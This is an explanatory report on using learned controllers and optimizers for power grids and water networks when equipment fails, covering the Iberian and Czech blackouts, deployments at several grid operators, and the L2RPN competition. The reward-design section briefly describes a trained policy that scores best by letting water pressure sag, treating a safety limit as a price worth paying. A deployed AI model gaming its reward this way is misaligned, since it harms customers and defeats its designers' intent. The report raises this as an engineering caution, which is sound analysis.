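# AI optimization of power grids and water networks when equipment fails

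## How power grids and water networks are run, and how failures spread

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through high-voltage lines, transformers and substations. A water network moves drinking water from wells, reservoirs and treatment works to taps through pumps, valves, pipes and tanks. Utilities have relied on automatic control for decades. Most of it is simple, either a rule written by an engineer or a calculation with a known method. Some utilities now use or test learned controllers, which are programs that learn how to choose actions from data or simulated experience. Such a program might switch lines, set generator output, disconnect customers in an emergency or decide when pumps run.

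When equipment is working normally, the case for this software rests mostly on money and speed. But lines fall, pumps seize, sensors drift and radio links drop out, and a controller that saves a few per cent in normal operation is not worth using if it makes such failures worse. How likely that is depends a good deal on the rest of the network, where other devices act long before any optimizer can and one failure can cause another.

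### Who acts on a grid, and how fast

The fastest devices are protection relays. A relay measures current or voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the reading stays past a threshold for longer than a set delay, which can be zero. Engineers call this a trip. It can take well under a tenth of a second and needs no message from a control room. A trip is meant to protect the equipment from damage, even if customers lose power.

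Over the next few seconds, automatic controls hold frequency and voltage steady. Alternating current runs at one frequency across a connected region, 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe. When customers draw more power than generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, so governors at power plants raise output. The U.S. Department of Energy warns that a large enough shortfall can permanently damage equipment and black out whole grids. To prevent this, the organizations that balance supply and demand may order load shedding, in which utilities disconnect some customers to save the rest of the system. Relays disconnect customers automatically when frequency drops too fast for anyone to give an order.

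Voltage is a more local affair, and it depends on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that swings back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, gives the working rule: producing reactive power pushes voltage up, and absorbing it pulls voltage down. A transmission line does both at once. The reactive power it adds to the grid is roughly

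B·V² − X·I²

where V is the voltage, I the current, and B and X are constants of the line. V hardly varies, so the current decides the sign. A heavily loaded line lowers the voltage around it and a lightly loaded one raises it. Large conventional generators correct for this continuously with automatic voltage regulators. Other devices work in steps, such as the shunt reactor, a coil that absorbs reactive power whenever someone or something switches it in.

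Human operators work on a scale of minutes. They monitor and control the grid through SCADA, a system that collects measurements from remote equipment and sends commands back to it. Because the measurements are incomplete and noisy, software called a state estimator uses them to calculate a consistent set of flows and voltages. Contingency analysis then uses this estimate to compute what would happen if each line, generator or transformer were lost in turn. If a predicted outcome looks bad, operators can change the output of generators (redispatch), or open and close lines and regroup connections inside a substation (topology actions).

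Schedulers decide hours or days ahead which plants will run and which lines can come out of service for maintenance. Those decisions determine which equipment is available to the faster layers of control.

### The N-1 rule and optimal power flow

Planners and operators share a basic standard, the N-1 rule, which requires a system with N components in service to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major one. For example, two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), might carry 60 MW apiece. The loading of a line is its flow divided by its limit, so each is loaded to 60 per cent. If one trips, its flow moves at once to the other, because electricity takes whatever path remains, and the remaining line is loaded to 120 per cent. Satisfying N-1 therefore means limiting the pair to 100 MW in total and paying for another 100 MW of capacity that sits idle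 while both lines work.

Optimal power flow (OPF) calculates the generator settings that minimize total generating cost within the network's physical limits. Supply must equal demand at every node, each generator must stay within its range, each line's loading must not exceed 100 per cent, and each voltage must stay inside its band. A security-constrained version repeats the network constraints for every contingency on a list, which enforces the N-1 rule but makes the problem far larger. To solve it in time, utilities often use a linear approximation that ignores voltage and reactive power.

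Under the N-1 rule, a grid should survive one loss, but it may not survive a second that comes before operators have rearranged the grid. Part of the Czech grid failed this way in July 2025. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, reports that a broken wire tripped a 400-kilovolt (kV) line. A couple of minutes later, generation fell unexpectedly in one part of the system, and overloads grew. An overloaded 220 kV line disconnected, the area's two remaining connection points tripped, and the area became an electrical island with far too little generation. Automatic load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency, and the island collapsed. The North American blackout of 2003 also spread from line to line, on a much larger scale.

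### Water networks have more time

In a typical water network, pumps lift treated water into tanks on high ground or in towers, and gravity feeds customers from there. Valves direct the flow, reduce pressure in low-lying districts and isolate broken pipes. Operators must keep pressure high enough for taps and fire hydrants to work and to stop dirty groundwater seeping in through leaks, but low enough to avoid bursting pipes.

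A water network's control layers resemble those of a grid. Motor protection stops a pump that overheats or runs dry. A small industrial computer at the pumping station follows a local rule, such as starting the pump when the tank falls to 40 per cent and stopping it at 90. A control room monitors the network through SCADA, and a scheduler may shift pumping to hours when electricity is cheap. If the link to the control room fails, the station can keep following its local rule. The rule then acts as a fallback controller, a simple, well-understood controller that takes over when the more sophisticated one is unavailable.

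Power grids and water networks differ in how much they can store. A grid's wires hold almost no energy, so supply must match demand at every moment. Water tanks let supply and demand differ for hours, so a utility that loses a pump at noon may have until evening to find another. But a pump that stops suddenly, or a valve that slams shut, sends a pressure wave down the pipe that can burst it within seconds. Most pumps also run on electricity, so in a blackout the tanks that depend on them can supply water only until they run empty.

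### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 local time on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) gives the lost demand as 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators investigated the blackout and published its final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes it as the most severe European blackout in more than 20 years and the first to spread through overvoltage. The blackout did not require any line to be overloaded, and if anything the lines were carrying too little power.

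The trouble began half an hour earlier with oscillations, in which power and voltage swing rhythmically. The first ran at 0.63 Hz from 12:03 to 12:08, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's 472-page report, traces it to power electronics in southern Spain. The second, at about 0.2 Hz, was a familiar one in which the Iberian grid swings against the grid on the far side of the continent. Under the protocol that Spain and France share, operators cut exports to France, put the direct-current link between the countries into a fixed-power mode, and reconnected lines inside Spain. Bialek counts ten reconnected lines, while *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) counts eleven. The oscillations died down. But with more lines sharing a smaller flow, each line carried less current, which raised voltages, though they stayed within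 the permitted range.

Then came the last minute and a half.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; small wind and solar units also ramp down or disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on overvoltage, taking 355 MW with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar trips across five provinces |
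| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting |

Spanish rules had renewable plants run at a fixed power factor, meaning that the reactive power they absorbed kept a constant ratio to the power they produced, regardless of voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this ratio is about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98, so the 500 MW reduction removed roughly 100 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) of absorption and pushed voltage up. The Granada trip removed another 165 Mvar. This created a loop in which higher voltage tripped more plants, and each trip removed more absorption and raised voltage again. Load shedding, which cuts off customers to stop frequency from falling, also reduces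 the load on the lines, and Bialek counts this among the causes of the further rise in voltage.

The panel found no single cause, and every control layer had a weakness. According to Bialek, the day's schedule included only ten conventional plants providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south, where the solar output was. One unit in Andalusia had dropped out the evening before. Gouverneur (2025) reports in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that another unit covered for it overnight, and that the Spanish operator concluded from its morning security assessments that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day.

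Spanish operators switched shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some when voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in service. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's judgement that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Automatic control should have covered those seconds, but the renewable plants did not react to voltage at all, and several large conventional generators, which faced no financial penalty for falling short, delivered the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time.

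Protection relays then completed the failure by disconnecting generators. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, but some generators were required to stay connected only up to that same 435 kV. Many relays had tighter settings than the rules permitted. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements.

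Regional coordination centres had found no N-1 violations in their planning for the day, Power Peak Digest reports. Albustami and Taha explain why these standard checks could miss the danger. Contingency analysis calculates the steady state after a loss and checks voltages on the transmission network, but the relays that mattered sat behind the plants' own transformers and acted within seconds on the voltages measured there. When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission side was at 417.9 kV, which would have been acceptable even in Portugal. They propose a check that uses a physical model, with no machine learning, to represent each relay's own voltage and delay. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism, the check flagged every event that set off a second trip within the relay's time window.

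Responsibility is still in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, which has a stake in the outcome, wrote that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". It blamed generators that tripped wrongly or failed to control voltage, and said its own reactors had worked correctly. The panel's list reflects less well on the operator because it includes the manual reactors, though the panel had no mandate to assign liability. The UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) criticizes the rules for not requiring renewable plants to control voltage, although the plants were capable of it. It adds that a change the operator wanted was awaiting regulatory approval. Spain's regulator, the CNMC, has opened about fifty sanction cases. It expects to close them by March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's for last, according to Qué!'s *Las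 multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). By 3 December 2026 it had calculated the first fines, for minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

The panel's briefing does not list an AI system among the causes. ENTSO-E's board chair, Damian Cortinas, said that nothing in the earlier factual report pointed to a cyber-attack, according to The Sun Malaysia. The grid also did not lack inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines; the panel concluded that even much more of it would not have kept Iberia in step with Europe. The panel's main remedies, having plants respond to voltage and reactors switch automatically, are conventional. ENTSO-E's summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), describes the solutions as already deployable.

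### What a learned controller is

At 12:20, the operators had to choose from a set of possible actions while respecting several limits at once, and side effects showed up minutes later. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to build software for control problems like this. It trains a controller by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, because no utility will let an untrained controller experiment on a live grid.

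Training runs in steps. The simulator supplies a state, a list of numbers such as line loadings, breaker positions, tank levels and the hour of the day. The controller picks an action, for example to open a line or start a pump. The simulator computes what the network does next and returns a new state along with a reward, a number that scores the result. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network with many thousands of adjustable weights. Early on its choices are close to random. After each batch of attempts the training program adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The aim is to make the expected value of

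r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

as large as possible, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less.

The reward carries everything the designers care about, and only that. For a pumping station it might be

r = −(electricity cost) − λ × (pressure shortfall)

with λ setting how much a shortfall hurts. If λ is too small, the policy that scores best may let pressure sag at the top of the hill whenever electricity is dear. A pressure limit in this form is a price, and a policy can find it worth paying.

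An optimizer such as OPF instead solves the problem afresh each time, using the current list of equipment and limits. When a line goes out of service, an engineer or a program deletes it from the equations, and the next solution accounts for the change. If no acceptable solution exists, a good solver will usually report that. A trained policy contains no such list. It turns a state into an action in a fraction of a second, using weights that were set in training and normally stay fixed. Whether the action makes sense with that line missing depends on whether training included similar outages or the policy happens to generalize to them. A gap between the conditions in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and equipment failure is a direct cause of it.

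When a controller solves the optimization problem afresh after a failure, the quality of the answer depends on the accuracy of the network model, and some problems are too large to solve in time. For example, twenty lines that can each be open or closed have 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, without counting the order of switching. A fast learned policy looks most attractive for these large problems. Many designs combine the two methods, with a policy that proposes an action and a conventional calculation that checks it. Engineers train some learned controllers without trial and error, by having them imitate solved optimal power flow (OPF) problems or operators' recorded decisions.

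Neither approach can account for what its model leaves out. An optimizer with no voltage constraints would have flagged no problem with Spain's reconnected lines, and a policy trained in a simulator without overvoltage relays would never have lost reward for reconnecting them.

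## Where utilities use learned optimizers, and with what authority

A blind spot in a learned controller causes damage only if a person or machine carries out the controller's choices. Grid operators have mostly left that step to people. The machine learning they describe using daily tends to predict quantities or search documents, and the tools that propose switching generally leave a human operator to do it.

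These systems differ first in how much authority they have. A forecasting tool makes predictions, and people decide how to act on them. A summarizing tool goes through records and flags what looks important. In advisory mode, the software recommends an action and a person decides whether to take it. In closed loop, the software acts without a person approving each action.

A system's stage of deployment is separate from its authority. Researchers can give a controller complete freedom in a simulator without risk to anyone. A utility can also run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its decisions don't take effect, and compare those decisions with what operators did. It makes sense to talk about a pilot or a system in operation only after that stage.

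A tool with little authority can still cause harm. Before the Iberian blackout, security assessments that were only advisory led the Spanish operator not to replace a generator.

| Operator | Task | Most the software may do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, Texas | Predict battery charge and flexible demand | Forecast | In use, August 2025 |
| CAISO, California | Check requests to take equipment out of service | Summarize and flag | In use, 2026 |
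| State Grid Jiaxing, China | Find information for dispatchers | Summarize | Pilot, expanding in December 2025 |
| PJM, eastern United States | Choose which customers to disconnect | Recommend | Study, 2024 |
| TenneT, Netherlands | Plan the next day's substation switching | Recommend | In use by April 2025 |
| Two European transmission operators | Plan switching with a faster search | Recommend | Test, May 2026 |
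| ISO New England | Control voltage | Nothing outside the study | Study, 2024 |
| Jiangsu, China | Control voltage and cut losses | Unclear | Control-centre prototype, around 2020 |
| Entergy Louisiana | Predict transformer failures, reroute power | Act, by one account | In use by early 2025 |

### Forecasts, and projects that never reached the control room

The broadest survey of the field is already old, because CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, collected the answers between late 2022 and early 2023, when assistants built on language models were only just appearing. Its brochure, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, draws on 109 participants, including 58 system operators, in 26 countries. CIGRE's working group then picked five applications for their maturity and the industry's interest in them: forecasting renewable output,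 assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congestion, which is the only one of the five that directly changes how power flows.

Forecasting is an easy place to start, because a utility can compare each prediction with what happened, and the model doesn't switch any equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools used by the operator, which manages 90 per cent of the Texas load. One predicts how much energy is left in grid batteries, and the other the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven fairly conventional models, most of them built from decision trees, with a neural network added for some extreme weather.

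The same review lists a detector of price anomalies as a current use, although ERCOT was still developing it. ERCOT's existing checks follow fixed rules and could miss some errors in the market's input data for more than six months. The review lists control only as a possible future use. ERCOT limits what it studies in real time because security-constrained optimal power flow takes so long to compute, and it thinks machine learning may help.

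PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., cancelled a project to forecast its exchanges of power with its neighbours because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team of volunteers tested the model. It did very well on some of the connections, and PJM had planned to put it into production.

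Another PJM model looked for unusual patterns in demand, and the anomalies it flagged visibly followed a storm across the region. The model worked in a narrow sense, and this is a rare published result from a real disruption. But no one had a reason to act differently because demand looked unusual, and PJM discontinued that project too. A third model was meant to identify outage tickets that involved switching on new equipment. Each company's tickets needed different preparation before the model could use them, so PJM left the job to people. No dramatic error ended these projects; PJM lacked the staff to maintain a model, could not act on its output, or found the data preparation too laborious.

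PJM's work on load shedding comes closer to control. During a 2022 derecho, a long and violent windstorm, PJM directed the utility American Electric Power to disconnect customers to prevent a further loss from setting off a cascade. PJM faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several exceeded limits, but its tools and procedures assume one contingency and one limit at a time. A later study used the storm to test software that had played no part in the response. The software calculates how much load to disconnect to relieve all the limits together, then uses a clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, to offer alternative sets of feeders, the lines that supply local districts. The method passed its tests, but participants in an internal PJM discussion concluded that an operator would have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a utility.

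### Assistants that read outage requests

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, has put a more ambitious assistant into daily use. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. An outage here means that a generator or line is out of service, often for planned work, not that there is a blackout. If reviewers approve a bad combination of outages, the grid can lose its N-1 margin before any equipment has failed.

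Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes the system that CAISO built with the software company OATI. The system divides the work among agents, which are programs that each handle one kind of task. One agent writes a nightly report on outages and flags anomalies. Another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. Khuhro also lists "autonomous agents", but their autonomy is limited to starting an analysis when an event triggers them. Human reviewers keep the final authority.

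The project moved quickly. In September 2025, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), still described it as a pilot combining generative AI, machine learning and fixed rules. *Here, at last* (DISTRIBUTECH, 2026), the programme entry for a February 2026 conference session sponsored by OATI, said the session would cover the project's deployment in an operating environment. Khuhro's article, from later in 2026, reports that it is live in production.

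CAISO reports that the software analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Reviewing the requests takes CAISO's teams about 40 hours of analyst time per outage day. These figures do not show how much time the software saves, because the eight minutes is computing time and the article does not give the hours that reviewers still spend once the nightly report is ready. It also gives no rate of missed conflicts, which would matter most for reliability. To test for missed events, the panel Khuhro describes recommended comparing the software with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. The figures are CAISO's, as relayed by Khuhro, a senior vice-president at its supplier, OATI.

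Dispatchers at State Grid Jiaxing, a Chinese distribution utility, use an assistant called Qihang for a similar purpose. One of them told China Daily (2025) that a pilot in the city of Pinghu had cut the time needed to find information by 30 per cent and made the handling of critical operations over 40 per cent more efficient. The utility is the only source for both figures, and the second is hard to interpret without a definition of efficiency. Qihang's makers intend it for events such as extreme weather, when dispatchers must piece together fault data and the responses of protection devices under time pressure, so a result from one such event would be more informative than an average.

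### Switching plans that a person approves

TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool that recommends topology actions. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers nine substations in a part of the 110 kV grid where new solar parks have changed power flows. In each substation, lines connect to heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the busbars. Opening the coupler is one such topology action. It splits the substation into two nodes, which sends power along different routes. This costs very little compared with paying generators to change their output.

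Operators check the next day's grid the evening before. For that check, GridOptions searches for strategies, each of which specifies a topology for every time step of the day. It first calculates the flows for all permitted topologies, both with everything in service and after each single loss, using the fast linear approximation that ignores voltage. It permits at most three open couplers and excludes any topology in which one loss would cut off part of the grid. A filter then keeps topologies that stay within limits for long stretches, since operators prefer to switch infrequently.

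The next step treats the day as a route-finding problem. Each point on the map is a topology at a given time, and moving to the next time step has a cost. The software looks for the route with the lowest total

Σₜ Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(sₜ₋₁, sₜ)

where sₜ is the topology at time t, each cᵢ measures something operators want to keep low, and the weights wᵢ set how much each of these counts. There are five such measures: line loading in the intact grid, line loading after a single loss, the number of times at which switching happens, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching between one topology and the next. No single set of weights is right, so the software draws many sets at random and solves the problem for each. It groups the results, keeps 20 to 30 varied strategies, and runs them through a full calculation in the simulator that TenneT already uses. The operator sees them in a table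 and chooses.

This procedure has no learned component; it combines brute-force calculation with a shortest-path algorithm from the 1950s. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission operator's control room. Viebahn is a co-author of that paper. The description is defensible if "AI" is used broadly, but GridOptions provides little evidence of how a trained policy would behave in the same control room.

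The deployed version is also simpler than the design. Running the whole search for each new day took too long, and operators would have found it hard to absorb a new set of strategies every evening. TenneT therefore settled on a shortlist drawn from a study of past days and revised perhaps once a month. Each evening the software only tests the shortlist against the next day's forecast.

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. That would bring a line heading for 110 per cent of its limit to or just under the limit. The figure comes from the tool's developers, who left the detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article. The reductions are in calculated flows, and the developers report no case in which a line failed while one of the strategies was in force.

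The evening study partly prepares for failure by testing every strategy against single losses, including the loss of a busbar. Its weak point is voltage. The search minimizes five measures, two of line loading and three of switching and open couplers, but none of voltage. Viebahn and colleagues list voltage deviations and dynamic stability as possible additions. TenneT's wider security process includes voltage checks, so an operator could catch a strategy that would raise voltages, as reconnecting lines did in Spain.

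*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes a newer, faster method that uses graphics processors to evaluate tens of thousands of candidate topologies. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary search that repeatedly alters good solutions and keeps the best of each kind. The method can load, optimize and validate a congested grid in under 15 minutes, and planners at two European transmission operators are testing it. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. An operator could also rerun the search after losing a line, but it would still be too slow for a case like the Czech one, where generation dropped a couple of minutes after the first line tripped.

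Estimates of how widely operators use such tools depend on what counts as use. Britain's system operator, NESO, found that 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States had topology-optimization tools "partially developed and operational", and that basic versions had cut costs by up to $100 million. In another account of its findings, NESO wrote that current tools are still confined to test environments or limited control-room support, and that only a handful of operators have begun to add machine learning. The two accounts are compatible. The most mature tools use linear formulas to relieve overloaded lines, much as GridOptions does.

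None of these organisations seems to be in a hurry to remove the operator. NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation* treats the technology as decision support, useful because people struggle to find the best combination of two or three topology actions by hand. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a thesis written at TenneT, describes the deployed tools, including GridOptions, as still in an "assistance mode" in which information goes only from the software to the operator. TenneT's own label has changed, though. A case study from LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, lists "ML-driven topology optimisation" among TenneT's measures against congestion. Viebahn and colleagues had suggested using machine learning to speed up their search, so TenneT may have added a learned component since. The phrase could equally be a loose description of the same tool.

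### Two possible cases of closed-loop control

One of the nine systems in the table is described as closed loop, and a second might be. The second is closer to what researchers usually mean by a learned controller. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports a prototype of this second system in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid. Its developers trained it in simulation, with periodic updates afterwards, to keep voltages within their permitted range and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines. They used soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning in which one neural network chooses actions, another estimates how good they are, and the reward includes a bonus for varied choices.

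The prototype exchanges data with the control centre's energy management system every five minutes and computes an action in less than 20 milliseconds, but it is unclear from the description whether any command went to equipment without an operator's approval. The evidence for the method's success consists of "numerical studies using actual power grid snapshots", which suggests that the developers calculated what the proposed actions would have done in recorded states of the grid. This is close to shadow mode. It is a stronger test than one on invented data, but it cannot show what happens when a generator responds late or a command never arrives.

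The speed also adds little on a five-minute cycle, where an answer in 20 milliseconds is about as useful as one in 20 seconds. The final sequence in Iberia lasted 84 seconds, so a controller on this schedule could have acted at most once during it. It might have helped more earlier, while voltages were rising slowly but still within limits.

Later work elsewhere suggests that Jiangsu did not open the way to routine use. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began from the premise that the use of deep reinforcement learning in actual grid operation "remains underexplored". Their study, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, by New Mexico State University and ISO New England, the operator for six north-eastern states, was designed to test the method's performance and limits.

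The system explicitly labeled closed-loop belongs to Entergy Louisiana, which uses smart meter data to predict which distribution transformers are about to fail. Stewart and colleagues say that utilities are cautious about fully autonomous grid optimization by AI, but they cite Entergy as a successful example of closing the loop. They repeat a trade-press claim that the system had prevented 536 outages and avoided more than 48,000 outage minutes by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems.

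This is the only case here with a reported running total of outages. The description combines maintenance, in which a crew replaces a weak transformer before it fails, with control, which reroutes power after a fault. Outages prevented by maintenance are hard to count because nobody can observe whether the old transformer would have failed that month. The reported minutes are also puzzling. They average about 90 per outage, which is plausible for the length of an outage but very low for a sum over every customer affected, which is how utilities often measure reliability. Readers can conclude little from the total without knowing how it was counted.

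### Older automation under the AI label

Entergy's rerouting may not involve machine learning. Utilities have long had automatic fault isolation on distribution feeders. When a fault trips a feeder, sensors along it show which section is damaged. A program opens the switches on both sides of that section and closes another switch to a neighbouring feeder, restoring power to customers beyond the damage. An engineer can write this sequence as rules. Stewart and colleagues credit the rerouting to the AI system but don't explain how it picks a route, and their description would fit a rule-based scheme alongside a learned failure predictor just as well.

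Topology optimization has a similar naming problem. INL's reference entry *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes these tools as combinatorial analysis that informs the operator and prepares a switching sequence. A program can do all that with equations and a search procedure, without machine learning. Model-based control is a related method. The software uses a physical model to predict the next few hours, picks the best plan, carries out the first step, and then solves the problem again with new measurements.

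Water utilities can run this kind of automation in closed loop without a learned controller. A pump scheduler uses a hydraulic model of the pipes and tanks, a demand forecast and the electricity tariff to compute the cheapest hours for pumping. SCADA can then start and stop the pumps on that schedule. At a sewage works, a feedback controller can read an oxygen sensor and adjust the blowers that supply air to the bacteria in the treatment tanks. Sewer operators can hold back storm water with gates controlled using level sensors or a model of the network.

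Often only the forecasting part of such a system is learned. A utility might replace the scheduler's old demand estimate with a neural network and leave the optimizer unchanged, and a supplier could then sell the whole package as AI. A buyer would benefit from asking which part was trained, because each part fails differently. An optimizer can plan around a broken pump once the hydraulic model excludes it. A burst main can mislead the forecast, because flow meters register the escaping water as a rise in demand. A model trained on normal days may then predict higher demand, causing the optimizer to schedule more pumping.

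## Switching and redispatch on transmission grids when lines fail

The best-documented tests of software handling a lost transmission line use simulated grids. In 2019 the French transmission operator RTE launched Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a competition series in which programs must keep a model grid running while demand and renewable output change and lines go out of service. RTE hoped to draw reinforcement learning researchers to the problem. Its simulator, Grid2Op, is open source, and many studies outside the competitions use it. The newest edition ran in 2026. *AI Competitions*, a notice from AI4REALNET, the research project behind that edition, also lists two sister contests on railways and air traffic.

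One of the five top-ranked entries in 2026 had no learned decision rule. Most earlier winners had combined learning with a lot of search, so it was unclear how much the learning contributed when lines failed.

### The rules of the competition

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules. The grid has 118 buses (the nodes where equipment connects), 186 lines and 62 generators. Each scenario covers a week in five-minute steps. At each step the controller receives the connections of every line and substation, the line loadings, the generators' output, a forecast for the next hour and the times of planned outages. It can then change the grid's topology, redispatch generators, cut back wind and solar output, or charge and discharge batteries.

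Han, Xu and Hill (2026) write in *Power Grid Topology Control* that topology actions cost little and that the breakers that carry them out can often withstand tens of thousands of operations. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *RL2Grid*, noting a debate about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. Choosing an action is difficult because there are so many options. A substation with two busbars and seven attached elements has 55 possible reconfigurations, and each extra element roughly doubles that number. A large substation in the bigger test grids has more than 65,000.

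The 2026 rules divide the grid into three regions. In each region, the controller may reconfigure one substation and open or close one line per step, and it cannot change that equipment again during a three-step cooldown. The simulator allows an overload for up to three consecutive steps before it trips the line, but it immediately trips any line loaded above 200 per cent. A scenario ends early if the power-flow calculation has no solution, or if the generators cannot make the requested changes and still balance supply and demand.

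*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), explains that the simulator itself handles voltage control and balances generation with demand. L2RPN therefore covers cascading overloads, which contributed to the Czech collapse of July 2025, but not the overvoltage trips that brought down the Iberian grid. Its five-minute time step also hides fast sequences such as the Czech one.

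These rules alone give a controller little reason to prepare for unannounced failures, so the organizers added an opponent in 2020. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025) describes it as a simple program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random. The 2026 opponent works separately in each region and has 22 lines on its target list. Attacks in a region are scheduled about 32 hours apart and last two hours on average. The most heavily loaded line on a region's list is four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded one. All three regions can lose a line at once, which is harsher than the N-1 rule, but the opponent never attacks the other 164 lines.

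Scoring has changed over the years. In 2019, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019), controllers earned points for spare capacity on the lines. The 2026 score for a scenario is

0.8 × (operating score) + 0.2 × (low-carbon score)

where both parts run from −100 to 100. The operating score falls as costs rise, including the cost of a blackout. A controller that fails immediately gets −100 on this part, and one that does nothing gets 0. The low-carbon score rises with the share of available renewable energy that the grid uses. A total of 64 thus mixes survival with economy, and it is not a percentage of failures survived.

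### Where the power goes when a line trips

A controller or operator can predict the effect of a lost line with a line-outage distribution factor, a standard number that gives the share of the lost line's flow that moves to another line. Write e for the line that fails and m for a line that remains. Suppose someone sends power from one end of e to the other while every line is in service. Let pₑ be the share that flows through e itself and pₘ the share that flows through m. The factor is

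L = pₘ / (1 − pₑ)

and the flow on m after the failure is

new flow on m = old flow on m + L × (old flow on e)

In a simple example, three identical lines form a triangle between A, B and C, and 90 MW flows from A to B. The route through C is twice as long electrically as the direct line, so it carries half as much, 30 MW compared with 60 MW. This gives pₑ = 2/3 for the direct line and pₘ = 1/3 for the route through C, so L = (1/3)/(1 − 2/3) = 1. If the direct line fails, all of its flow therefore moves to the route through C, which then carries 30 + 1 × 60 = 90 MW.

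If each line has a limit of 80 MW, the direct line is loaded to 75 per cent before the failure and the detour to 37.5 per cent. After the direct line fails, the detour is loaded to 112.5 per cent, and switching cannot help because no other route is left. An operator who follows the N-1 rule would have limited the transfer to 80 MW in advance. A controller under competition rules could instead wait for the failure, then raise generation at B by 10 MW and lower it at A by the same amount before the simulator trips the detour.

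In a grid with many parallel routes, the factors are usually well below 1 because several lines share the diverted flow. If pₑ equals 1, there is no other route, the denominator is zero, and losing the line splits the grid. The calculation is quick because it uses the linear approximation, which leaves out voltage. The factors are also valid for only one topology, so every switching action or failure makes them out of date. On the competition platform, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' program read from a copy of the grid that the platform never updated, so it used the initial topology's factors throughout. A fuller simulation checked every candidate action those factors produced, which should have limited the harm.

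### How a typical controller chooses an action

Most L2RPN controllers work through the same four stages, though the details differ.

The controller first compares the highest line loading with an activation threshold, often above 90 per cent. Below the threshold, it either does nothing or reconnects lines and returns substations to their usual configuration. A joint winner introduced the threshold in 2019, and van der Sar and colleagues report that every later competition solution they reviewed used one. The threshold saves computing time and avoids needless switching. In the triangle, however, loading would not have reached a 90 per cent threshold until the direct line had already failed. A controller built this way corrects overloads but needs an extra component to keep the grid N-1 secure.

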